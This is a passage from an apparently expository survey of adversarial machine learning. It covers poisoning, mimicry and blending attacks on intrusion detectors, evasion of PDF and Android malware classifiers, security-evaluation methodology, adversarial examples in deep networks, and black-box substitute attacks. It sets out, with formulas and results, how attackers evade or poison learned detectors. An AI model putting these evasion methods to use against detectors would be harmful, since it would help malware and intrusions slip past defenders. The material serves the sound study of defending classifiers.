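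The experiments, which used simulations, recorded traffic and standard datasets, show that poisoning is possible but provide little evidence of how often it happens. Newsome and colleagues noted in 2006 that automatic worm-signature generators were not yet in wide use, and Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that spammers' known attacks on working filters were mostly attempts at evasion. In recent theory, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still treats the share of malicious data as essentially a lower limit on the error rate, but this worst-case limit cannot predict how many attackers will attempt poisoning.

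The risk of poisoning is probably greatest where strangers can supply both the data and the labels. Huang and colleagues singled out web-based email because a spammer can open accounts there and deliberately mislabel messages.

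## Evasion of malware and intrusion detectors

An attacker who cannot influence a detector's training can still disguise what the detector inspects. A spammer can add innocent words without changing the sales pitch. Someone disguising a malicious program has less freedom, because a careless change can stop the program from working. Researchers studying malware and intrusion detectors therefore had to consider that the ideal disguise may not exist as a real file, a problem that work on the spam games had mostly set aside.

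### Mimicry and blending

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that monitor the programs on one computer. These detectors record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. The detector that Wagner and Soto examined stores every run of six consecutive calls it observes during normal operation, and later treats any run missing from this database as suspicious.

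In a mimicry attack, the intruder has already taken control of a program and makes it do harm through calls that look normal. Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, and M the set of sequences that achieve the intruder's goal. The attack is possible if and only if the sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

M is large because the intruder can pad the harmful calls with others that don't affect the attack. Suppose a simpler detector accepts only the pairs open–read and read–write. It would flag a write that directly follows an open, but the intruder can avoid this by inserting a read between them. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as padding. Most such detectors also ignored the details of each call, so opening the password file looked the same as opening a harmless one.

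They tested the idea on a detector called pH, which they had trained for two days on a file server. A program that searched for an overlap between A and M ran in less than a second. At first it found none for an existing attack, because three of the attack's calls always caused a mismatch. The researchers then replaced those steps by hand with others that would do similar harm, and the search found a sequence with no mismatches. They checked this sequence against pH's database but did not build a working exploit. They also assumed that the intruder could predict most of the database and take control of the attacked program unnoticed.

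In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) studied a similar attack on detectors that inspect network traffic. Their target, PAYL, records how often each byte or pair of bytes occurs in normal packets and flags packets whose frequencies differ too much. In a polymorphic blending attack, the attacker encodes the harmful code so that its byte frequencies are close to normal, then adds padding to bring them closer.

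Finding the best encoding is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but the attacker only needs an encoding that is good enough. Against the single-byte version of PAYL, standard optimisation software took 6.5 seconds on average and came within 0.2% of the best solution. Against the byte-pair version, a hill-climbing search took about ten minutes. With PAYL's threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the smallest successful attack needed 1,460 bytes of traffic against the single-byte version and 2,190 against the byte-pair version, so modelling pairs made evasion harder but did not prevent it.

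Fogla and Lee contrasted blending, which alters an attack so that it falls within the region of normal traffic, with the Berkeley group's causative attack, which shifts the region itself. In the 2006 taxonomy, blending is an exploratory attack.

### The dispute over PDF malware

PDF files can contain scripts and other embedded programs, so they are convenient carriers for malware. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, built a detector that classifies files by how their parts are nested rather than by what they contain. Its features record which paths through this structure occur in the file. In a laboratory test on about 129,000 files, it caught 99.9% of the malware with 0.01% false positives.

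The researchers then tried to evade two support vector machines that used these features. The linear one gives each feature a fixed weight. The nonlinear one uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures how similar a file x is to each training example xᵢ:

k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

where γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The effect of adding a feature therefore depends on everything else in the file.

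Šrndić and Laskov assumed that an attacker can add content to a malicious PDF but cannot remove any, since removal might break the attack. They took the benign file that the classifier was most confident about and copied all its features into the feature vectors of 5,000 malicious files. The RBF classifier then missed only two more of these files, 30 instead of 28. The paper gives this increase as 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%.

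The same attack reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to about 50%. The paper also calls this a 50% success rate, but half the test files were benign. If the accuracy figure includes them, nearly all the malicious files evaded detection.

Šrndić and Laskov called the copying "the strongest conceivable mimicry attack". They suspected that the RBF classifier resisted it because its nonlinear calculation is hard to invert, but they had no rigorous explanation. A ten-week test on newly submitted files gave some reason for doubt. In one week, 1,842 malicious files arrived with exactly the same structure, probably from a single source. The detector represented them all as one point just on the benign side of its boundary, so it missed every one, and its miss rate for the week reached 37%. There is no evidence that the sender was trying to evade this detector.

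Later in 2013, a team that included both designers of the structural detector replaced copying with optimisation. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used a classifier score g(x) that is positive for malicious files and negative for benign ones. Starting from a malicious file with features x⁰, the attacker's problem is to

minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

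subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰

An attacker who knows the classifier uses its real score for ĝ. Otherwise, ĝ is the score of a surrogate, a classifier that the attacker trains to imitate the target. The sum runs over n benign examples xᵢ and grows as x becomes more similar to them. The parameter h sets how close x must be, and λ sets how much weight the similarity gets. The features are counts of keywords that describe the objects in a PDF. The distance d is the number of added keywords, and the condition x ≥ x⁰ means that the attacker can only add keywords.

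The attacker solves the problem by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the attacker repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction. For a linear classifier, the gradient never changes. If a file scores 3 and one keyword has a weight of −0.4, adding that keyword eight times brings the score to −0.2. For a nonlinear classifier, the attacker recalculates the gradient after every step.

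The search can stall if the score hardly changes around the starting point. The gradient of the neural networks in this experiment contains the factor g(1 − g), where g is the network's output, between 0 and 1. The factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999, so the attacker gets almost no guidance from a very confident network. The term that rewards resemblance to benign files then gives the search a direction.

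Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs, using half for training. At a 0.5% false positive rate, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear classifier. The RBF classifier was harder to evade, but it also failed with more keywords. Neural networks seemed much more secure until the researchers included the term that favours resemblance to benign files. An attacker who trained a surrogate on only 100 files, labelled by querying the target, did almost as well as one with full knowledge of the target.

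*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 survey, treats the gradient attack as the first evidence that nonlinear malware detectors can be evaded, contrary to the earlier report. The survey is right about nonlinear detectors in general, but the two experiments differed in more than the attack, because the structural detector used different features and 20 times as many training files. The gradient attack showed that nonlinearity alone does not protect a classifier, but it did not settle whether the structural detector would withstand a stronger attack than copying.

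Attackers who cannot remove content from a malicious file can also start with a harmless file and hide the malicious part inside it. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) called this reverse mimicry in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*. The file's structure is mostly benign from the start, and the researchers reported that the technique easily defeated structural detectors.

### From feature vectors to working files

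Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, used real files to attack PDFrate, an online service that detected malicious PDFs. PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that voted on each file, and it reported the percentage that voted "malicious". Its designers had described 135 of its 202 features. The researchers inserted content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers skipped, which let them set 35 of the 135 features to chosen values and increase another 33.

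In "Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier" (2014), Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov studied attacks on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files. They sorted attackers by whether they know much or little about the features, the training data and the classification algorithm, which gives eight scenarios. They tested only the four in which the attacker knows the features, because they knew of no technique for the others. They used 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, which scored almost 100% before modification. An attacker who knew only the features reduced the median score to about 33%. Knowing the training data and algorithm as well reduced it to about 28%, so keeping those secret would have helped little once the features were known. PDFrate's designers had not specified a threshold, but under a simple majority vote the median file would have been classified as benign.

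PDFrate's designers had proposed adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked only if the real attack closely matched the expected one. Otherwise, detection accuracy fell below 10%. However, they admitted that a defender who knew what to look for could trivially detect the content they inserted.

In 2016 Xu, Qi and Evans also allowed the attacker to remove content. They used genetic programming, which keeps a population of altered files and repeatedly makes new variants of the most promising ones, as judged here by the detector's score. To check that a variant still worked, they opened it in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and looked for the original malicious network activity. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detector's internal workings.

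The method produced evasive versions of all 500 malicious files in the study, against both PDFrate and Hidost, an RBF classifier. In a later dissertation, Šrndić describes Hidost as a generalisation of the structural features from 2013. This largely settled the dispute, because working files had now evaded a nonlinear classifier that used features of this kind.

Researchers made similar progress against detectors of Windows malware. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides attacks by the feedback they require: the model's gradient, a numerical score, or only a verdict of malicious or benign. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that uses the gradient of MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The attacker appends 2 to 10 kilobytes to the end of the program.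 The program does not use these bytes, so it works as before, but a defender could remove them before running the detector.

### Feature space and problem space

Researchers distinguish the feature space, which contains the numbers a classifier receives, from the problem space, which contains the real files or programs those numbers represent. A detector only needs to convert files into numbers, but an attacker who starts from the numbers has to convert them back into a file. Several files can have the same feature vector, and some vectors correspond to no file.

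The table shows how this happens in one of Šrndić and Laskov's gradient attacks on PDFrate. It compares a malicious PDF with the feature vector the attack calculated and the file the researchers' software managed to build.

| Property | Original file | Calculated vector | File built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Version code | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Length of the author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
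| Characters in the name, counted by type | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Page keywords | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Position of the first form keyword | 7.0% of the way through | 7.0% | 0.7% |

Some of the calculated values were impossible, such as a negative file size and a length of zero for an 11-character name. The software also could not remove the JavaScript keywords, since it only inserted content. The form keyword stayed about 192 bytes from the start, but its relative position changed because the file had grown almost tenfold. The software skipped impossible values and came as close as it could to the others. The resulting files were usually close enough to the calculated vectors to be useful for evasion, so an attacker can still use an impossible vector as a guide to building a real file.

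Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, turned such difficulties into a general framework. An attack has to satisfy four constraints:

- **Available transformations:** the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not deleting it.
- **Preserved semantics:** what must stay the same, such as a program's malicious behaviour. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests or on changes that are safe by design.
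- **Plausibility:** whether the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the disguise survives ordinary clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

Earlier attacks often did badly on the last constraint. Grosse and colleagues, for example, had disguised Android malware by adding entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions. A defender can undo this by looking for permissions that the app never uses. Pierazzi and colleagues compared several other attacks, including these:

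| Attack | Available transformations | Preserved semantics | Plausibility | Robustness to preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic evasion of PDF detectors | Add or remove parts of the document | Tests in a sandbox | PDF readers can still open the file | Fails if the defender ignores misleading features, such as the presence of fonts |
| Bytes appended to Windows programs | Add bytes at the end | The original code is unchanged | Not considered | Fails if the defender removes redundant bytes |
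| Their own attack on Android detectors | Add code from benign apps | The added code never runs | The code comes from real apps, and the altered app still starts | Designed to survive the removal of redundant code |

### Side effects and the Android experiment

Making a desired change to a program often requires other changes. If an attacker adds a function from another app, the function may need further code to run, and that code has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. Let φ be the procedure that converts a program z into its features x, and T a sequence of changes to the program. The attacker looks for a T that satisfies the four constraints and minimises

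f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η)

where δ is the intended change in the features, η contains the side effects, and f is negative when the attack succeeds. The side effects can help or harm the attacker. Suppose an app scores 0.7 and any score below zero counts as benign. A piece of code that contributes −0.8 but brings in features worth 0.3 lowers the score by only 0.5, so the attacker needs two such pieces instead of one or must find a cleaner one.

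Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack exists only if some permitted change to the feature vector would also fool the classifier. Such a change does not guarantee a real attack, because there may be no program with the resulting features. The guarantee holds if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, which is roughly the case for the pixels of a digital image.

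A defender can use this result to rule out real attacks by checking feature vectors, but only if the permitted changes include every change a real attacker could make. Many studies limit how much the features may change. For images, such a limit keeps the change hard to notice, but a program can gain hundreds of features without its user noticing. A detector that is secure within the limit may therefore still be open to attack.

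The Android experiment tested DREBIN, a linear support vector machine whose features include an app's permissions and web addresses. It also tested Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about both classifiers. The researchers collected pieces of code from benign apps, along with the code each piece depended on, and estimated each piece's total effect on the classifier's score. Their software then transplanted the most useful pieces into malicious apps.

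The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Before any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set and missed 10%, while Sec-SVM detected 4,108 and missed 31%. Every altered app that the researchers built evaded the classifier it targeted, and building one typically took minutes. This 100% success rate excludes apps for which the transplant software crashed. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, but this could not test everything an app might do. Both detectors examine an app's code without running it, so the result is weak evidence about detectors that observe behaviour.

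### The distinction in attack taxonomies

The Berkeley taxonomy does not distinguish between feature space and problem space. Under it, an attack that only calculates a feature vector and one that produces working malware are both exploratory attacks on integrity. The model that Biggio and colleagues used in 2013 separates them, listing changes to input data and changes to feature vectors as different attacker capabilities. The 2020 survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* records whether each attack depends on an "invertibility assumption", meaning that the attacker can turn a feature vector back into a file.

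Most researchers at the time gave this step little attention. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years. About 40 concerned malware, and many of those worked only in the feature space.

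## Security evaluation by attacker goal, knowledge and capability

Studies of spam filters, worm signatures and malware detectors each made their own assumptions about the attacker, so their methods were hard to apply to other systems. Biggio, Fumera and Roli, at the University of Cagliari, turned the Berkeley taxonomy into a general test procedure in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014). The designer describes an attacker, simulates the best attack available to that attacker, and measures how much worse the classifier performs.

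An ordinary test uses training and test data from the same source, so it provides little evidence of how well the classifier handles data that someone later alters to defeat it.

### Reactive and proactive arms races

*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) described the usual contest between attackers and designers as a reactive arms race. The attacker studies the system and devises an attack, and then the designer studies the attack and repairs the system. For example, newly disguised spam gets through until the designer retrains the filter.

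In a proactive arms race, the designer models an adversary, simulates the attack, evaluates the damage and develops a countermeasure if the damage is serious, all before releasing the system. The designer then repeats the process on the improved design.

Roli and colleagues recommended this in addition to reactive repairs. They expected it to delay each round of the reactive race, because attackers would need more time, skill and resources to find a new weakness. They did not measure the delay, and such effects are hard to measure even in hindsight. For example, spammers sent fewer image-based messages after filters began to analyse pictures, but Roli and colleagues noted that the images may instead have become too expensive to produce and send.

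### The attacker model

The attacker model of Biggio and colleagues has three parts:

- **Goal:** the security violation the attacker wants and whether it concerns particular inputs, as in the Berkeley taxonomy. The designer expresses this as a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through.
- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained classifier's parameters, and what feedback the classifier gives.
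- **Capability:** whether the attacker can change training data, test data or both, how many examples of each class, which features and by how much. An attacker may also be able to change the proportions of the classes, for instance by adding malicious examples to the training data.

The model assumes a rational attacker, so the three parts together determine the best attack. Biggio and Roli later wrote this as a single problem:

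maximise S(D′, θ) over all D′ in Φ(D)

Here D is the attacker's original data and D′ is an altered version. The attacker's goal determines the measure of success S, θ is the attacker's knowledge, and the attacker's capability determines Φ(D), the set of permitted alterations.

Biggio and Roli distinguished three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target system. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but has to train a surrogate model on other data. A black-box attacker knows none of these exactly, but Biggio and Roli objected to claims that such an attacker needs no knowledge at all. For example, adding code that never runs cannot fool a malware detector that only observes what programs do, so the attacker has to know at least what kind of features the detector uses.

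### From the model to a curve

The test procedure has four steps:

1. Specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and work out the best attack.
2. Describe how the attack changes the data. If the attacker controls a share q of the examples in class y, their distribution becomes p(x | y) = q · p_attack(x | y) + (1 − q) · p_original(x | y).
3. Build training and test sets that follow the changed distributions.
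4. Train and test the classifier on these sets in the usual way.

The designer then repeats the test with stronger attacks and plots performance against attack strength, such as the number of altered words or the share of poisoned training data. This plot is called a security evaluation curve. At zero attack strength, it shows the result of an ordinary test.

A small example shows why the whole curve matters. Suppose two spam filters add up the weights of suspicious words and block a message if the total exceeds 3.5. Filter A gives "pills" and "casino" a weight of 4 each and three other words 0.3 each. Filter B gives all five words a weight of 1.8. Of 100 test spam messages, 80 contain all five words and 20 contain only "pills" and "casino". The spammer knows the weights and misspells the heaviest words first.

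| Words misspelled per message | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spams caught by filter A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spams caught by filter B | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

If the filters also treat legitimate mail equally well, they score the same on an ordinary test. Filter A is better against one misspelling, because it blocks any message containing either "pills" or "casino", but Filter B is better against two or three. The right choice depends on how many words a spammer can misspell before the advertisement stops working.

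### Tests on spam, biometrics and network traffic

Biggio and colleagues found a similar difference among real spam filters. They trained support vector machines and logistic regression classifiers, both linear, on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. They trained each type with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words as features, which gave eight candidate filters. The simulated spammer knew every weight and could add or misspell a limited number of words.

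Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well. Under attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength. After 30 to 50 changes per message, all the filters let every spam through, even at settings that wrongly blocked up to 10% of legitimate mail.

The second test concerned a biometric system that combines fingerprint and face scores. Many people expected such systems to be more secure because an impostor would have to fake both. The researchers used scores from 517 people and simulated a perfect fake by replacing one of an impostor's scores with the genuine user's. At a setting that accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors, a perfect fake face raised the impostors' success rate to 10%, and a perfect fake fingerprint raised it to about 70%.

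One fake can be enough because the system multiplies the evidence from the two scores. If the fingerprint score makes a genuine user 10,000 times more likely and the face score makes a genuine user 100 times less likely, the combined evidence still favours a genuine user by 100 to 1, so the system accepts the impostor. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that assuming perfect fakes may be too pessimistic, so fakes in practice would probably succeed less often.

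In the third test, the attacker poisoned an intrusion detector that learns the byte frequencies of normal traffic. The detector was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, and the designer had to choose γ, which controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The attacker added packets with the same byte frequencies as planned intrusions. Scrambling an intrusion's bytes would produce such a packet, which would do no harm that might expose the attack.

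Without poisoning, the detector with γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than the one with γ = 0.01. It performed worse once attack packets made up about 1% of the training data, or roughly 200 of 20,000 packets. The performance of the detector with γ = 0.01 hardly changed until attack packets exceeded 30% of the training data. With a high γ, the detector treats a small region around each training packet, including the attacker's, as normal. A lower γ gives a smoother boundary that a few unusual packets barely affect.

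This attacker was unusually well prepared, because the poisoned examples had exactly the same features as the intrusions in the test. The researchers changed only the feature values and did not build real packets.

### Simulation and proof

Laskov and Kloft had already proposed a more mathematical approach in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* (2009). The analyst specifies the learning system and the attacker's constraints, finds the best attack, and proves an upper bound on what it can achieve. Such results include bounds on how far an attacker can move the centre of a hypersphere detector.

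Kloft and Laskov argued in 2010 that experiments cannot establish security, because security concerns what could happen, not only what happens on average. Biggio and colleagues adopted the idea of expressing the attacker's goal as a quantity to optimise, but used simulation instead of proof. They accepted that their results depend on the data used, but argued that a complete mathematical model of a real application and its attackers may be very difficult to build.

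The two approaches overlap when the designer can compute the best attack exactly. In the spam test, changing the words with the largest weights is the best strategy against a linear filter, so no spammer with the same limits could do more damage on that test data. For more complex classifiers, the simulated attack may be weaker than the best one, and the curve can then make a classifier look safer than it is.

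### Weaker attackers and the FAIL model

Tests that give the attacker full knowledge can also exaggerate the danger. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to study weaker attackers. They described attackers along four dimensions, abbreviated as FAIL: the features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm the attacker uses as a substitute, the training instances the attacker has, and leverage, meaning the features the attacker can change. Šrndić and Laskov's study of PDF detectors had varied the first three. Suciu and colleagues added leverage and checked whether earlier studies had stated and tested the attacker's limits on each dimension.

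Further experiments tested an evasion attack on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The attacker used a surrogate network to prepare altered images, then used them against the target, with 100 attempts in each experiment.

| Limit on the attacker | Success against the surrogate | Success against the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Knows only the central 62% of pixels | 86% | 7% |
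| Can change only the central 62% of pixels | 80% | 80% |
| Can change only the central 18% of pixels | 80% | 4% |
| Has only 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| Uses a network with one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |

Being unable to change the border of the image did not make an attacker less successful, but attackers who did not know about the border almost always failed. Attackers with limited knowledge would also have overestimated their chances, because their images worked well against the surrogate. Earlier experiments had found success rates above 80% for attackers without the original training data. Suciu and colleagues attributed the difference to a training method that had made those earlier surrogates closer copies of the target.

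They also designed a poisoning attack, StingRay, and tested it on the Android malware detector DREBIN. To make one malicious app pass as benign, the attacker adds some of that app's features to benign apps and releases them, expecting others to label them benign and use them for training. When the attacker had full knowledge, the attack succeeded for half the targets and reduced the detector's overall performance by only about 1%. The success rate fell to 12% for an attacker who knew 60% of the features and to 3% for one who knew 20%.

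Suciu and colleagues considered secret features the most promising defence for linear classifiers such as DREBIN. The Cagliari group was more cautious about relying on secrets, which can leak. A secret that protects one system also may not protect another. Secrecy did little, for example, to protect an image classifier against StingRay. Attackers who knew 39% of each image succeeded in 63% of cases, and those who knew 66% succeeded in 71%, compared with 70% for an attacker with full knowledge.

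### The matrix of 2018

In their 2018 journal survey, Biggio and Roli sorted the main attacks by the attacker's goal and by the data the attacker can change. Biggio's 2025 lecture includes an updated version of this classification.

| Data and year | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, 2018 | Evasion | None listed | Model extraction and model inversion |
| Test data, 2025 | Evasion | Sponge attacks | Model extraction, model inversion and membership inference |
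| Training data, 2018 | Poisoning that allows later intrusions, including backdoors | Poisoning that causes as many errors as possible | None listed |
| Training data, 2025 | Backdoors and targeted poisoning | Indiscriminate poisoning and sponge poisoning | Poisoning that makes later privacy leaks easier |

Sponge attacks make a model use excessive time or energy. An early version of the idea dates from 2010, when Barreno and colleagues suggested that an attacker could overload a spam filter with images that take a long time to analyse. Huang and colleagues described privacy attacks through training data in 2011. An empty cell in the 2018 matrix therefore meant that an attack was not prominent at the time, and a designer who used the matrix as a checklist would have missed it.

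### Attacks the designer does not imagine

A designer can simulate only the attacks that someone has thought of. Roli and colleagues conceded in 2013 that their approach does not cover unknown or changing aspects of the adversary, but argued that it still delays the attacker. They also tried to predict the next targets, naming voice and gait recognition, video surveillance and clustering algorithms, which group unlabeled data. These predictions mostly applied familiar kinds of attack to new systems, which is easier than foreseeing a new kind of attack.

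Biggio and Roli described the remaining problem as one of "unknown unknowns". They suggested that systems learn to recognise inputs unlike anything in their training data and ask a person for help when necessary. But this would not catch an attack whose features match those of ordinary data.

The simulation may also leave out part of the system. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) noted in *Pattern recognition systems under attack* that an attacker can sometimes exploit simple errors in components that do not learn, such as the software that reads a file before classification. A curve for the classifier alone would not show these errors.

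Even a familiar attack can give misleading results if the designer simulates it badly. In his 2025 lecture, Biggio pointed out that a failed attack does not prove that no successful one exists. He and his colleagues had found errors in the attack code of widely used software libraries. In one case, a defence for image classifiers seemed to maintain 94% accuracy under attack, but accuracy fell to 0% after they corrected the test.

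Biggio judged that the field had made "still small progress after 20+ years", largely because reliable evaluation is difficult. He expected large language models to be even harder to evaluate, because researchers lack a clear definition of what a secure model should do. He was more hopeful about systems that have few input features and give attackers little freedom. One example in his lecture is a web firewall that detects malicious database commands. Attackers can disguise these commands only in ways that keep them working. More robust training raised the firewall's detection rate for disguised attacks from 40% to over 90%.

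## Adversarial examples in deep networks and the vocabulary they changed

In 2013, while the Cagliari group was working on spam and malware detectors, deep-learning researchers found a similar weakness in image classifiers. They were trying to understand what deep neural networks learn, rather than studying attackers. These networks pass an input through many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights between them. The researchers named the altered images they found "adversarial examples", and much of the older vocabulary soon changed to fit the new term.

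### Small changes to images

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports that changes people can hardly see can make a network misclassify an image. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers were looking for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification, and expected to see a different background or a distorted object.

Let x be an image whose m pixel values lie between 0 and 1, f(x) the class the network gives it, and l a wrong class. The problem is to find the change r that will

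minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r staying between 0 and 1

where ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Solving this exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The loss is low when the network is confident that the image belongs to class l, and c sets how much a large change counts against the attacker. They tried different values of c to find a small change that still produced class l.

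"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that small alterations could cause misclassification for every image tested. In one example, the network AlexNet classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Random noise did far less damage. Handwritten digits with so much noise that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly 51% of the time.

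The altered images also fooled other networks, an effect now called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection in half and trained networks on each half. They then altered test images to fool one network and tested them on two others.

| Network shown the altered images | Errors, smallest effective change | Errors, change strengthened to 0.1 | Errors, random noise of 0.1 |
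|---|---|---|---|
| Different design, same training half | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same design, other training half | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fooled one network rarely fooled another trained on different data, but larger changes often did. An attacker without access to the target therefore has a much better chance of success if the change is somewhat larger than the minimum.

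### One step along the gradient

Many researchers suspected that adversarial examples arose because deep networks are highly nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. Suppose a linear classifier has n inputs. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by

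ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 1 and shifts of 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 × 1 × 1,000 = 10. If the attacker chose the direction of each shift at random, most of them would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.3. An image can have 100,000 inputs or more, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one.

This reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method:

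x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error that training tries to reduce, θ the network's weights and y the true class. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but the attack uses the gradient to adjust the image, and needs only one gradient calculation instead of a long search. With ε = 0.25, the attack made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

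Because the method is fast, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. This adversarial training reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped.

The linear explanation is less secure than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments on networks made up of many linear regions. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. A network can still be roughly linear overall along a path that crosses many regions, so the result counts mainly against the strict version of the explanation.

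### Goals and knowledge

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, drew up a taxonomy for attacks on deep networks. It covers only attacks on finished classifiers and only integrity, so two of the three Berkeley axes, influence and security violation, have a single value. In their place, the taxonomy grades the attacker's goal, from easiest to hardest:

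- **Confidence reduction:** make the network less sure of its answer.
- **Misclassification:** get any wrong answer.
- **Targeted misclassification:** produce some input that the network assigns to a chosen class, such as a pattern of speckles that it classifies as a 3.
- **Source/target misclassification:** make the network assign a particular input to a chosen wrong class, such as a given image of a 7 to the class 3.

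The other axis is the attacker's knowledge, which has five levels. The strongest attacker has the training data and the complete network, including its weights. The second has only the network, and the third has only similar training data. The fourth can submit inputs and see the outputs, and the weakest has only a collection of past inputs and outputs. Papernot and colleagues called this order loose. An attacker who can send unlimited queries might do better than one who has similar data but no access to the network.

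Their own attack requires access to the network but not its training data. It calculates how each pixel affects each output, then changes the pixels that do most to produce a chosen wrong class. On MNIST, it produced that class in 97.1% of attempts, changing an average of 4% of the pixels (about 32 of 784).

### Attacks through a substitute

A year later, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, described an attacker who sees only the class that a remote network assigns to each query. The attacker builds a substitute, or surrogate, as follows:

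1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit, and ask the target to classify them.
2. Train a substitute network on the answers.
3. Shift each image slightly in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for its class, and ask the target to classify the new images.
4. Add these to the training set, retrain the substitute and repeat.

Each round doubles the training set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images help the substitute learn where the target's answers change. The attacker then uses the substitute's known gradients to create adversarial examples and sends them to the target.

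A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these adversarial images, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The researchers had set up all three models through their own accounts, so they did not attack anyone else's system. However, the services had trained the models without revealing how the models worked.

The 2013 attack on malware classifiers had already used a surrogate. The new attack needed neither a large set of real training data nor knowledge of the target's design. It also got around some defences that made the target's gradients useless, because the attacker didn't need those gradients.

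### Norms as a threat model

Most researchers limited the size of the change an attacker could make, which they measured with a norm. The L₀ norm counts the altered pixels, L₂ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L∞ is the largest change to any pixel. If an attacker changes one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the L₀ norm is 2, the L₂ norm is 0.5 and the L∞ norm is 0.4.

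Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built this limit into the training problem. They looked for the weights θ that

minimise the average, over images x with true classes y, of max L(θ, x + δ, y)

where L is the loss and the attacker chooses the worst change δ from a permitted set S. In their experiments, S contained every change with an L∞ norm of at most ε. The set does the same job as the permitted alterations Φ(D) in the Cagliari model, but in many later papers it became nearly the whole threat model.

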